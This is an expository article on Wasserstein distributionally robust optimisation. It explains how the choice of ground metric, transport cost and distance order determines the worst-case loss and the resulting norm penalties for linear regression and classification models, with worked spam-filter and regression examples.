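# Ground metrics in Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation: which data perturbations a model is trained to resist

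## Robust optimisation over a Wasserstein ball

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way to fit models, or make other decisions, when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. The modeller specifies a set of candidate distributions and picks the model whose worst-case expected loss over the set is lowest. In the Wasserstein version, the set contains every distribution obtainable by moving the training points a limited average distance. The ground metric is the function that measures the distance between two data points.

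The modeller has to choose this metric. For linear models, the choice determines the regularisation penalty, a term added to the training loss to keep the weights small. Measuring moves in the infinity norm gives an l1 penalty (the sum of the absolute weights), and using the Euclidean norm gives an l2 penalty (the Euclidean length of the weight vector).

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit the general idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Most early work followed Scarf in using moments to define the set of candidate distributions. Because very different distributions can share the same moments, such sets still include implausible distributions however much data is collected. Balls around the observed sample avoid this problem because the modeller can shrink the radius as the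 sample grows. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019) apply Wasserstein balls to regression and classification in general, extending the robust logistic regression they proposed in 2015.

### Training by average loss

A supervised learner is trained on n samples, each a pair (x, y) of an input x with d features and an output y. The output is a number in regression and a label, +1 or −1, in classification. A linear model has a weight vector w and predicts from the score w·x. Training usually picks the w with the lowest average loss over the samples. This average is the expected loss under the empirical distribution, which gives each sample probability 1/n.

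Suppose a spam filter's two features are how often an email uses "free" and "winner" per hundred words. The training sample has three emails, all spam (label +1), with inputs (1, 0), (3, 0) and (5, 0). A real sample would also include legitimate mail. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), is zero when the score w·x has the same sign as the label y and a magnitude of at least 1. The weights (1, 0) give scores of 1, 3 and 5, so the average loss is zero. The weights (1, −10) give the same scores, because no email in the sample contains "winner". However, on a spam email with input (3, 1), the second model's score is −7 and its loss is 8.

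Larger samples are rarely this lopsided, but milder forms of the problem persist. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, distinguish two problems with average-loss training. The sample may be a poor or corrupted representation of the true distribution, and the fitted model may do badly on new data even though it fits the old data well. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, illustrate the effect of corrupted samples using ordinary least squares, where a few outliers pull the fitted line well away from most of the points. Minimisation makes overfitting worse because searching many models for the lowest average loss partly selects for accidents of the sample, an effect that one branch of the literature calls the optimiser's curse.

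### Transport between distributions

To guard against distributions near the sample, we need a way to measure how near two distributions are. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. A coupling is a plan for reshaping one pile into the other, specifying how much sand goes from each origin to each destination. The amounts leaving the origins must match the first pile, and the amounts arriving at the destinations must match the second. Sand from one origin may go to several destinations. Formally, a coupling is a joint distribution of two points whose marginals are the two given distributions.

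Suppose the three spam emails turn into three others, still spam, with inputs (3, 0), (5, 0) and (7, 0). Each email carries a mass of 1/3, and the price of moving a unit of mass is the ordinary distance between the inputs. Here are four couplings, with emails named by their first feature:

- Every email moves up by 2. The average distance is (2 + 2 + 2)/3 = 2.
- The email at 1 goes to 7 and the others stay put. The average is (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2.
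- The email at 1 goes to 7, the one at 3 to 5, and the one at 5 back to 3. The average is (6 + 2 + 2)/3 ≈ 3.33.
- Every email splits into three equal parts, one for each destination. The average is 22/9 ≈ 2.44.

Every plan has a transport cost of at least 2, because raising the mean of the first feature from 3 to 5 requires moving the data by at least 2 on average. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the lowest transport cost of any plan, so here it equals 2.

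For a general order r ≥ 1, one raises each ground distance to the power r before averaging, finds the plan with the lowest average, and takes the r-th root:

W_r(P, Q) = ( min over couplings π of E_π[ d(z, z')^r ] )^(1/r)

Here d is the ground metric, and z and z' are the two ends of a move. When both sets have the same number of points on a line, all of equal mass, Chen and Paschalidis give a shortcut for computing the distance by sorting both sets and matching them in order. In the example, this matching moves every email up by 2, so the distance is 2 for every order r. The plan that moves a single email from 1 to 7 also gives 2 at order 1, but it gives √(36/3) ≈ 3.46 at order 2.

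Some papers start from a transport cost, the cost of moving one unit of mass. It may be the ground metric, a power of it, or a function that isn't a metric, which is why Chu and colleagues use the term "Wasserstein discrepancy". *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) bounds the transport cost by δ without taking a root. When that cost is the squared ground distance, the radius in units of distance is √δ.

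### The ball and the min-max problem

The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution Q whose Wasserstein distance from the empirical distribution P_n is at most ρ. Robust training then solves

min over w of max over Q in the ball of E_Q[ loss(w; x, y) ]

The inner maximum is the worst-case expected loss of the model w. The problem can be read as a game in which the learner chooses w, then an adversary who sees w picks the distribution in the ball that maximises the expected loss. When ρ = 0, the ball contains a single distribution and the problem reduces to average-loss training. Modellers often choose ρ by cross-validation, which compares models trained with different radii on data held out from training.

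In the spam example, a ball of radius 2 contains the distribution in which every email gains two uses of "winner" per hundred words. The weights (1, 0) and (1, −10) have the same average loss on the original emails. Under the shifted distribution, (1, 0) still has zero loss, but (1, −10) has losses of 20, 18 and 16, so its worst-case expected loss over the ball is at least 18.

The modeller can also restrict the values that perturbed data points may take. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give as examples pixel intensities, which have a known range, and blood glucose, which cannot be negative. Without such limits, the adversary can use inputs that no real process would produce.

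### The ground metric as a price list

The ground metric applies to whole pairs, so it has to put a price on changes of output as well as changes of input. For classification, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use

d((x, y), (x', y')) = ‖x − x'‖ + κ if the labels differ, and ‖x − x'‖ if they agree,

where κ, the output cost, is the price of flipping a label. A formula like this works as the modeller's price list for perturbations. Low prices belong on the changes that the modeller expects or fears, because the adversary will be able to afford a lot of them and training will have to produce a model that withstands them. High prices belong on implausible changes. An infinite price forbids a change altogether, so κ = ∞ amounts to treating every label as exact.

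The norm on inputs determines the rest of the ground metric. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all features, the Euclidean norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the infinity norm counts only the largest absolute change. The table gives the order-1 distance from the three spam emails to three altered samples. Its last column uses a fourth metric, which multiplies the absolute change in "free" by 3 and the absolute change in "winner" by ½, then adds the results.

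| Change made to every email | Infinity norm | Euclidean norm | l1 norm | Weighted metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" up by 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| "free" and "winner" both up by 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 | 7 |
| "winner" up by 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

At a radius of 3, the infinity-norm and Euclidean balls contain the first two altered samples, and the l1 ball contains only the first. At a radius of 2.5, the Euclidean ball no longer contains the second. The weighted ball of radius 3 contains the third altered sample but not the first two, and the third lies outside all the other balls. Flipping one label without changing the inputs moves the distribution a distance of κ/3, so the result is in the ball of radius 3 whenever κ is at most 9.

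For a given radius, the infinity-norm ball contains the Euclidean ball, which contains the l1 ball, because a vector's infinity norm is at most its Euclidean norm, which is at most its l1 norm. The metrics therefore differ partly in the size of their balls, and a modeller could offset some of that difference by adjusting ρ. No adjustment of ρ removes the effect of the weighted metric, however, because it reverses which changes count as small.

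Distances also depend on the units of each feature. If someone records "winner" per thousand words instead of per hundred, every distance along that feature grows tenfold, though the emails are the same. Chen and Paschalidis therefore discuss how to choose a metric for standardised data, in which each feature has its mean subtracted and is then divided by its standard deviation.

### An average budget, and what the order changes

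The radius limits an average over the sample. The adversary may therefore move many points a little or a few points far. If a fraction m of the total mass moves and each part of it travels the same distance, a budget of ρ pays for a distance of ρ/m at order 1 and ρ/√m at order 2. For a sample of 1,000 points and ρ = 0.1, this gives:

| Samples moved | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
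| all 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.2 | 0.1 |

Order infinity is the limiting case, in which the distance is the longest single move in the transport plan whose longest move is as short as possible. Each sample can then move up to ρ, however far the others move, and the worst-case expected loss is the average of each sample's worst loss within distance ρ. Chen and Paschalidis describe robust classification work by Bertsimas and colleagues that likewise bounds the perturbation of each input separately.

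At order 1, the perturbation can be even more concentrated than the table suggests, because a coupling can split a sample's mass. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues study regression losses with bounded slope, where inputs and outputs can take any value. They construct distributions that get arbitrarily close to the worst case by moving a tiny fraction of one sample's mass very far. With three samples and ρ = 2, for instance, one per cent of a single sample's mass could move 600 units. This is absurd as a picture of future data, but it does not harm the calculation as long as the loss grows at a steady rate, since moving a small mass far then adds as much expected loss as moving a large mass a little.

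They also compare this adversary with a weaker one, who has the same average budget but must move each sample whole. The weaker adversary can never raise the expected loss above the worst case over the ball. The two losses are equal if, for every w, at least one sample already lies where the loss has its steepest slope.

With a squared loss, moving a mass m by a distance ρ/m adds a term of order ρ²/m to the expected loss. This grows without bound as m shrinks, so an order-1 ball makes the worst case infinite for any model with a nonzero weight on an unrestricted feature. An order-2 ball lets the mass move only ρ/√m, so the term becomes m(ρ/√m)² = ρ², which stays finite. Blanchet and colleagues therefore pair squared loss with squared distance for linear regression. If the loss grows linearly, an order-2 adversary gains in proportion to ρ√m and does best by perturbing the whole sample.

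Raising the order at a fixed ρ can only shrink the ball. If one of the three spam emails gains 6 uses of "winner" and the other two are unchanged, the new distribution is at distance 2 from the sample at order 1, about 3.46 at order 2 and 6 at order infinity. If all three gain 2 uses, the distance is 2 at every order. A modeller therefore has reason to prefer a high order if they expect slight noise everywhere, and order 1 if they worry about a few grossly wrong records.

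### Balls that only reweight the sample

Many robust methods measure how close two distributions are with a divergence, which compares the probabilities they give to the same points. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a distribution Q that gives the n samples probabilities q_1, …, q_n, the divergence relative to the empirical distribution is the sum of q_i log(n q_i). It is infinite if Q puts any mass outside the sample, so every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball around the empirical distribution only reweights the observed points.

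The divergence is about 0.06 if the three emails are given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, but infinite if every email changes by a millionth of a unit. Changing the emails' probabilities cannot produce an email that contains "winner", so the model with weights (1, −10) has a worst-case expected loss of zero however large the radius.

This does not hold for every divergence. Kuhn and colleagues point out that some, such as total variation, remain finite for distributions with mass outside the sample, although much of the literature adds a condition that excludes such distributions. These divergences penalise new mass equally wherever it lies, so an email that differs from a sampled one by a single word is penalised as much as a page of gibberish. Chen and Paschalidis report an image-retrieval example by Gao and Kleywegt in which a Kullback-Leibler ball admits a pathological distribution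 more readily than the true one, because the divergence does not depend on how similar two colours look.

Reweighting the data with a divergence ball seems natural when the mix of cases may change but the cases themselves stay the same. It also makes the inner maximisation a finite convex problem. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result by Lam that, in large samples, a ball based on the reversed Kullback-Leibler divergence gives the least conservative confidence bound on expected loss at a given confidence level. But a divergence ball uses no ground metric, so it cannot treat some changes to an email as small and others as large.

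### Unit balls, dual norms and slopes

The unit ball of a norm is the set of vectors of norm at most 1, which here are the changes to an input that a budget of 1 allows. In the plane, the l1 ball is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The Euclidean ball is a disc that touches the diamond at those four corners. The infinity-norm ball is a square around the disc, with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Changing each of 100 features by 1 gives a vector with infinity norm 1, Euclidean norm 10 and l1 norm 100.

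How much can an adversary with a budget of 1 add to the score w·x? The answer is the dual norm of w, defined as the largest inner product of w with any vector in the unit ball. For w = (3, 4):

- In the square, the best move is (1, 1), which adds 3 + 4 = 7. This is the l1 norm of w.
- In the disc, the best move is (0.6, 0.8), which adds 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, the Euclidean norm of w.
- In the diamond, the best move is (0, 1), which adds 4, the infinity norm of w.

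The dual of the l_q norm is the l_p norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the l1 and infinity norms are dual to each other and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

The Lipschitz modulus of a function f is its steepest slope in a given norm, meaning the largest value of |f(x) − f(x')| / ‖x − x'‖ over all pairs of distinct points. The absolute value |t| has modulus 1. The square t² has no finite modulus on the whole line because it keeps getting steeper, rising by 21 between 10 and 11 and by 2,001 between 1,000 and 1,001. The modulus of the score w·x is the dual norm of w, so for w = (3, 4) it is 7, 5 or 4 when inputs are measured in the infinity, Euclidean or l1 norm, respectively. The hinge loss has slope at most 1 in the score, and as a function of the input it has the same three moduli.

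By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between two distributions equals the largest difference between their expected values of any function with Lipschitz modulus at most 1. The earlier argument from the mean of the first feature was an instance, with that feature as the function. Kuhn and colleagues note that, by this theorem, the expected loss under any distribution in an order-1 ball of radius ρ exceeds the training average by at most ρ times the Lipschitz modulus of the loss. For the hinge loss with w = (3, 4), fixed labels and ρ = 0.1, this bound is 0.7 under the infinity norm, 0.5 under the Euclidean norm and 0.4 under the l1 norm. Each bound is ρ times a norm of the weights, which is the form of a regularisation penalty.

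## How the worst case over the ball becomes a norm penalty

If the model is linear, the adversary in an order-1 ball can get arbitrarily close to the Lipschitz bound on the expected loss. The worst-case expected loss therefore equals this bound, which is the average training loss plus a multiple of a norm of the weights. An order-2 ball with squared loss gives a similar formula containing the square root of the average loss.

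Both derivations assume that inputs can take any value and that outputs are exact (κ = ∞), so the adversary moves only inputs. The loss is a convex function L of one number, which is the prediction error w·x − y in regression and the margin y(w·x) in classification. The margin is positive when the model predicts the right label. The l_q norm measures changes to the input, and ‖w‖_p is the dual norm of the weights.

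### From many features to one score

Moving an input by Δ changes the score by w·Δ. By the definition of the dual norm,

|w·Δ| ≤ ‖w‖_p ‖Δ‖_q,

a bound known as Hölder's inequality. Let u be a change of length 1 for which w·u = ‖w‖_p. No other direction is better for the adversary. A move of length t along u raises the score by t‖w‖_p, and the opposite move lowers it by the same amount.

Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extend this fact from single points to distributions. As the data distribution ranges over a ball of radius ρ, of any order, the distribution of the margin ranges over exactly the one-dimensional ball of radius ρ‖w‖_p around the training margins. It stays within that ball because each margin moves at most ‖w‖_p times as far as its input. It reaches every distribution in the ball because moving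 an input a distance of |t|/‖w‖_p along u or −u shifts its margin by t, so any plan for moving the margins within radius ρ‖w‖_p corresponds to a plan for moving the inputs within ρ. The same argument works for prediction errors, since y stays fixed.

For a fixed w, the ground norm therefore affects the worst case only through ‖w‖_p. For example, the weights (5, 0) have a dual norm of 5 under the infinity, Euclidean and l1 ground norms, so a model with these weights has the same worst-case expected loss under all three.

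### The order-1 worst case

Take any distribution Q in the order-1 ball and a coupling π that turns the training sample into Q at an average distance of at most ρ. Write x for the start of a move and x' for its end. Because the marginals of π are the two distributions, the difference between their expected losses is the average change of loss along the moves:

E_Q[loss] − E_{P_n}[loss] = E_π[ change in L ]
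≤ lip(L) · E_π[ |w·(x' − x)| ]
≤ lip(L) · ‖w‖_p · E_π[ ‖x' − x‖_q ]
≤ ρ · lip(L) · ‖w‖_p.

Here lip(L) is the Lipschitz modulus of L as a function of the margin or the prediction error. The second line uses this modulus, the third uses Hölder's inequality, and the last uses the budget.

To make all three inequalities nearly tight, the adversary has to spend the whole budget and move mass along u or −u to where the loss is steepest. Because the loss is convex, its slope approaches its steepest value far out in one of these two directions. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues therefore split off a share ε of one sample's mass and move it a distance of nρ/ε in that direction. The moved mass is ε/n of the total, so the transport cost is (ε/n)(nρ/ε) = ρ for any ε. As ε shrinks, the distance grows and the average slope along the path approaches lip(L), so the increase in expected loss approaches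 ρ · lip(L) · ‖w‖_p.

The adversary must choose whichever of u and −u moves the data point toward the steep part of the loss. The hinge loss is steep at negative margins, so the adversary moves a spam email (label +1) along −u, which lowers its score, and a legitimate email (label −1) along u.

Suppose that there are 100 samples, that w = (3, −1) and ρ = 0.1, and that the infinity norm measures distance. The dual norm is 3 + 1 = 4, so the average hinge loss can rise by at most 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The adversary picks a sample with a margin of 3, whose hinge loss is zero:

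| Share of the sample moved | Distance | New margin of the moved part | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −37 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 100 | −397 | 0.398 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | −3,997 | 0.3998 |

The shortfall arises because the hinge loss is flat between margins of 3 and 1, so the adversary uses up budget crossing that stretch without raising the loss. Moving less mass wastes less of the budget there. If the sample had started at a margin below 1, moving all of it would have raised the average loss by exactly 0.4.

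With the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), no distribution attains the limit. The slope approaches −1 as the margin falls but never reaches it, so reducing the margin by any amount raises the loss by less than that amount.

Since these distributions come arbitrarily close to the upper bound, the two sides agree:

worst-case expected loss = average loss + ρ · lip(L) · ‖w‖_p.

Different perturbations can produce the worst-case value that the formula gives. Chu and colleagues reach it by giving each sample its own budget of ρ and sending a share ρ/D of its mass to a large distance D. With the hinge loss and every training margin below 1, moving every sample by ρ gives the same value. A single order-1 worst-case distribution is therefore not evidence that the model is especially vulnerable at the samples that move.

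### Classification and regression losses

The hinge and logistic losses both have a steepest slope of 1. Blanchet and colleagues state the resulting equalities for the two most common linear classifiers. For logistic regression, the worst-case expected loss is

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i w·x_i)) + ρ‖w‖_p,

and for the support vector machine, which trains with the hinge loss, it is

(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − y_i w·x_i) + ρ‖w‖_p.

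Their δ equals ρ here because the transport cost is the distance itself. The first expression is ordinary regularised logistic regression. Robust logistic regression from 2015 matched it only approximately, but Blanchet and colleagues match it exactly by assigning an infinite transport cost to label changes.

Other losses change the multiplier. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues work out three cases for regression:

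| Loss | Cost of a prediction error | Steepest slope | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber, threshold h | Half its square up to h, then linear | h | ρh‖w‖_p |
| Insensitive (support vector regression) | Zero up to a tolerance, then one per unit | 1 | ρ‖w‖_p |
| Pinball (quantile regression at level τ) | τ per unit too low, 1 − τ per unit too high | the larger of τ and 1 − τ | ρ times that slope times ‖w‖_p |

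For the 90 per cent quantile, the pinball loss is 0.9 for each unit by which a prediction is too low and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too high. The adversary therefore moves inputs so that the model's predictions are too low, and the penalty is 0.9ρ‖w‖_p.

As h increases, the Huber loss approaches half the squared loss, but the penalty grows in proportion to h without limit. An order-1 ball therefore gives no finite penalty for squared loss, which needs separate treatment.

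### Strong duality

For squared loss, the average training loss is the mean squared error, MSE. There is a quick way to bound its worst case over an order-2 ball. After the adversary's moves, each residual is the old residual plus a change of size at most ‖w‖_p times the distance moved. Chu and colleagues apply Minkowski's inequality, which is the triangle inequality for root mean squares:

√(E_Q[loss]) ≤ √MSE + √(E_π[ (w·(x' − x))² ]) ≤ √MSE + ρ‖w‖_p.

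Squaring both sides gives a bound of (√MSE + ρ‖w‖_p)². To show that the adversary can reach it, and to find out how, Blanchet and colleagues use strong duality. This theorem replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number λ ≥ 0:

max over Q in the ball of E_Q[loss] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ² + (1/n) Σ φ_λ(x_i, y_i) },

where

φ_λ(x_i, y_i) = max over x' of { loss(w; x', y_i) − λ‖x' − x_i‖_q² }.

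The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of squared distance. Instead of facing a fixed budget, the adversary may move each sample any distance, but λ times the squared distance is subtracted from the loss, and φ_λ is the largest value the adversary can reach on that sample after the subtraction. The term λρ² is the budget ρ² multiplied by the same λ.

Wherever x_i moves, the loss there is at most φ_λ(x_i, y_i) plus λ times the squared distance moved. Averaging this bound over any coupling whose mean squared distance is at most ρ² shows that the expression in braces is an upper bound on the worst case for every λ. The theorem also states that the smallest of these upper bounds equals the worst case, which is harder to prove. This equality needs only weak continuity conditions on the loss and the transport cost, and it allows infinite costs, which the assumption of exact outputs requires.

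Strong duality turns the maximisation over all distributions in the ball into n separate problems, one per sample, followed by a minimisation over λ.

### The order-2 worst case for squared loss

Start with a single sample whose residual is e = y − w·x. If the adversary moves it a distance t, the best they can do is to push the residual away from zero by t‖w‖_p, at a price of λt². They therefore maximise

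(|e| + t‖w‖_p)² − λt² = e² + 2|e|‖w‖_p t − (λ − ‖w‖_p²)t².

If λ is less than ‖w‖_p², this grows without limit as t increases, and so does its value at λ = ‖w‖_p² unless e is zero. Such prices are too low to give a useful bound. If λ is greater than ‖w‖_p², the expression is a downward parabola in t. Its peak is at

t = |e|‖w‖_p / (λ − ‖w‖_p²),

and its value there is φ_λ = e²λ / (λ − ‖w‖_p²).

Averaging φ_λ over the sample replaces e² with MSE. What remains is to minimise λρ² + λ·MSE/(λ − ‖w‖_p²). Writing μ for λ − ‖w‖_p² turns this into

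MSE + ρ²‖w‖_p² + μρ² + MSE·‖w‖_p²/μ.

Only the last two terms depend on μ. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at μ = ‖w‖_p√MSE/ρ, and it is then 2ρ‖w‖_p√MSE. The total is a perfect square:

worst-case expected loss = MSE + 2ρ‖w‖_p√MSE + ρ²‖w‖_p² = (√MSE + ρ‖w‖_p)².

Substituting the best μ into the formula for t gives the distance that each sample moves:

t_i = ρ|e_i| / √MSE.

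The adversary moves each sample by a distance proportional to its residual, so a sample that the model fits perfectly does not move. The mean of the squared distances is ρ², which uses the whole budget, and every residual is multiplied by the same factor, 1 + ρ‖w‖_p/√MSE. If MSE = 0, the formula still holds and gives ρ²‖w‖_p², and the adversary can divide the budget among the samples in any way.

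The same method recovers the order-1 result and explains why mass escapes to infinity there. When the transport cost is distance itself, the adversary gains at most lip(L)‖w‖_p in loss per unit of distance, from which λ is subtracted. If λ is at least lip(L)‖w‖_p, no move gives a net gain, and φ_λ is just the current loss. If λ is smaller, the adversary can make the net gain arbitrarily large by moving a sample far enough towards the steep end of the loss. The smallest usable λ is therefore lip(L)‖w‖_p, and multiplying it by ρ gives the penalty. Under squared distance, each extra unit of distance adds more transport cost than the one before, so every sample has a best place to stop.

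### An example with five samples

Let w = (3, −1) and ρ = 0.1, and suppose five samples have residuals of 0, 1, −1, 3 and −3. Their mean squared error is 20/5 = 4, so √MSE = 2 and each sample moves a distance of 0.05|e_i|. The samples with residuals of 3 and −3 move farthest, by 0.15. The table uses the sample with a residual of 3.

| Ground norm | Dual norm of w | Change to the input | New residual | Worst-case squared loss |
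|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | 4 | (−0.15, +0.15) | 3.6 | 5.76 |
| Euclidean | 3.162 | (−0.142, +0.047) | 3.474 | about 5.36 |
| l1 | 3 | (−0.15, 0) | 3.45 | 5.29 |

In the first row, the change lowers the score by 3 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.15 = 0.6, which raises the residual from 3 to 3.6. The other residuals also grow by 20 per cent, to 0, 1.2, −1.2 and −3.6, so the mean of the five squares is 28.8/5 = 5.76. The Euclidean adversary spreads the change over the features in proportion to their weights, while the l1 adversary changes only the first feature, which has the larger weight.

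Other ways of spending the same budget achieve less. Under the infinity norm:

| Use of the budget | Distances moved | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the residuals | 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 | 5.76 |
| Equally | 0.1 each | 5.44 |
| All on one sample with a residual of 3 | 0.224 | 5.23 |

To see why, suppose that the adversary moves each sample a distance t_i in its worst direction. The new mean squared error is

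MSE + 2‖w‖_p · average of |e_i|t_i + ‖w‖_p² · average of t_i².

The budget fixes the last term. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the middle term is largest when the distances are proportional to the residuals. Minkowski's inequality holds with equality under the same condition, so the quick upper bound is exact.

The equal split in the second row gives the worst case for a ball of order infinity.

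Because the order-2 adversary acts mostly on badly fitted samples, the robust problem is still sensitive, like least squares, to gross errors already in the training data. The training sample enters the formula only through MSE, which outliers inflate. The penalty limits how much predictions can change when inputs move, but it does not give erroneous records less weight.

### The square-root Lasso

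Training minimises the worst case over w. Squaring a non-negative quantity does not change where its minimum lies, so the order-2 robust problem has the same solutions as

min over w of { √MSE + ρ‖w‖_p }.

With the infinity norm as the ground norm, the penalty is the l1 norm and the problem is the square-root Lasso, a regression method already in use before Blanchet and colleagues showed that it solves a Wasserstein robust problem. Their theorem covers every l_q ground norm with q greater than 1, which excludes l1. The result of Chu and colleagues applies to any norm.

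The ordinary Lasso adds its penalty to MSE instead of √MSE. Setting the slopes of the two objectives to zero shows how they correspond. If w solves the square-root problem with radius ρ and does not fit the data perfectly, it also solves the Lasso problem

min over w of { MSE + c‖w‖_1 } with c = 2ρ√MSE,

where the last MSE is that of the solution. The two methods can therefore produce the same models, but a modeller who uses the Lasso has to know how large the errors are before choosing c. Chu and colleagues cite several works showing that the square root makes the best penalty weight independent of the noise level.

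Recording prices in pence instead of pounds multiplies the outputs by 100. The weights for the same model are also 100 times as large, so √MSE and ‖w‖_1 both grow by a factor of 100, and the same ρ still gives that model. This is as expected, because ρ is a distance between inputs and doesn't depend on the units of the output. In the Lasso, MSE grows by a factor of 10,000 and ‖w‖_1 by only 100, so c has to be 100 times as large to give the same model.

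The link between robustness and penalties is older than its Wasserstein version. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues credit El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) with what seems to be its first discovery. Their adversary perturbs the whole data table, with a limit on the sum of squared changes. If only the inputs of the n samples may change, limiting that sum to nρ² is the same as limiting the mean squared Euclidean distance to ρ². The order-2 Wasserstein adversary can reach its worst case without splitting any sample, so the two adversaries raise the squared loss equally.

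Xu and co-authors found in 2010 that limiting the changes to each feature separately leads to the Lasso. If the root mean square of the changes to each feature can be up to ρ, the adversary has more freedom than in the infinity-norm ball, because it can use the full allowance for each feature on different samples. The worst-case loss is still the same, (√MSE + ρ‖w‖_1)².

### Other orders

Root formulas are not peculiar to squares. Wu and colleagues prove that if the loss is ψ^r for certain functions ψ, including the absolute error, the insensitive loss and the hinge loss, then the worst case over an order-r ball with r greater than 1 is

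( (average of ψ^r)^(1/r) + ρ‖w‖_p )^r.

A support vector machine that squares the hinge loss therefore has a worst case of this form over an order-2 ball.

They also show that the absolute error, not raised to any power, has the worst case "average loss + ρ‖w‖_p" at every order of the Wasserstein distance. Its slope has the same size everywhere, so the adversary gains nothing by moving inputs far or by favouring some samples. It can push every residual away from zero by moving every input a distance of ρ, and this perturbation stays within the ball of radius ρ at every order. For many other losses, a formula of this kind gives only an upper bound on the worst case when the order exceeds 1.

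### The norm and its square

Ridge regression minimises MSE + c‖w‖₂², and the usual support vector machine minimises the average hinge loss plus c‖w‖₂². Both methods are widely used, but neither objective is the worst-case expected loss of an order-1 problem with a norm as its ground metric. Doubling the weights doubles the effect of any given input change on the score, so it doubles the order-1 penalty but quadruples the squared penalty. For ridge regression, the order-1 worst case of the squared loss is also infinite.

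An order-2 ball produces a squared norm together with a cross term. In the Euclidean row of the example, the worst case is the sum of the training error of 4, a cross term 2ρ‖w‖₂√MSE of about 1.26, and a squared term ρ²‖w‖₂² of 0.1. A ridge objective with c = ρ² omits the cross term and comes to 4.1, well below the worst case of about 5.36.

Even so, the two kinds of penalty can select the same model. Suppose w minimises the average loss plus ρ‖w‖₂. No other weight vector of the same length can have a lower average loss, because its total would then be lower too. The same holds for a squared penalty. Both methods therefore find the best fit at a given length, and they differ in how the penalty weight determines that length. For classification with a Euclidean norm, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a result by Xu and co-authors that for every ρ there is a c that gives the same solutions,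 and vice versa.

The one exception occurs when the radius is large enough that the norm penalty makes the solution exactly w = 0. For the hinge loss, this happens once ρ reaches the Euclidean length of the average of y_i x_i, because the penalty then rises at least as fast as the average loss can fall. A squared penalty has zero slope at w = 0, so no finite c gives the same solution unless that average is zero.

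Away from this extreme, comparing the slopes of the objectives gives the radius that corresponds to a fitted model:

- for the usual support vector machine, ρ = 2c‖w‖₂;
- for ridge regression, ρ = c‖w‖₂/√MSE, in an order-2 ball.

For example, a ridge model with c = 0.05, ‖w‖₂ = 3.162 and √MSE = 2 is also the robust solution for a Euclidean order-2 ball of radius 0.079. The radius depends on the fitted weights and errors, so a modeller cannot work it out from c before training, and the same c may correspond to a small ball on one dataset and a large one on another.

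It is possible to make ridge regression itself a worst-case loss by giving up the norm. Chu and colleagues list a transport cost that achieves this:

d(z, z') = ‖z' − z‖₂ ‖z' + z‖₂,

where z stands for the whole pair (x, y), so outputs can move too. Let b be the vector (w, −1), so that the prediction error is b·z. The difference between two squared errors factorises:

(b·z')² − (b·z)² = [b·(z' − z)] [b·(z' + z)] ≤ ‖b‖₂² d(z, z').

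The coupling argument for order 1 then bounds the worst case by MSE + ρ‖b‖₂² = MSE + ρ(‖w‖₂² + 1). The expected loss approaches this bound when a vanishing share of the mass is sent far out along b. The added ρ does not depend on w, so the problem is ridge regression with c = ρ.

This cost is not a metric, because it puts a point and its mirror image through the origin at distance zero. It also assigns a higher cost to moves further from the origin. On a line, the cost of moving from 0 to 1 is 1, and the cost of moving from 10 to 11 is 21. This increase exactly offsets the growing steepness of the squared loss, which is why the worst case stays finite at order 1. The cost is harder to defend as a description of errors in data, since few measuring processes would justify a cost 21 times as high for a one-unit error at 10 as at 0.

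## Infinity-norm, Euclidean and l1 distances compared

The ground norm affects a linear model's worst case only through the dual norm of the weights, so ground norms differ in how heavily they penalise each weight vector. That penalty depends on the adversary's most damaging perturbation of the data.

### The adversary's best move

The adversary's best moves for two features carry over to any number of features. Suppose the adversary has a budget of 1 for a single input and wants to lower the score w·x.

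- Under the infinity norm, the adversary shifts every feature by the full allowance of 1, against the sign of its weight, and the score falls by ‖w‖₁.
- Under the Euclidean norm, the adversary moves along −w, changing each feature in proportion to its weight, and the score falls by ‖w‖₂.
- Under the l1 norm, the adversary spends the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the score falls by ‖w‖_∞.

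An infinity-norm budget allows small errors in all features at once, like those caused by overexposing a photograph or by a temperature change that affects every instrument in a laboratory. An l1 budget allows a large error in one feature, such as a mistyped number, a dead sensor or a word that a spammer adds to an email. A Euclidean budget permits both kinds and limits only the sum of squares. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) describes how a Euclidean attack blurs an image slightly, while an l1 attack leaves specks like salt-and-pepper noise.

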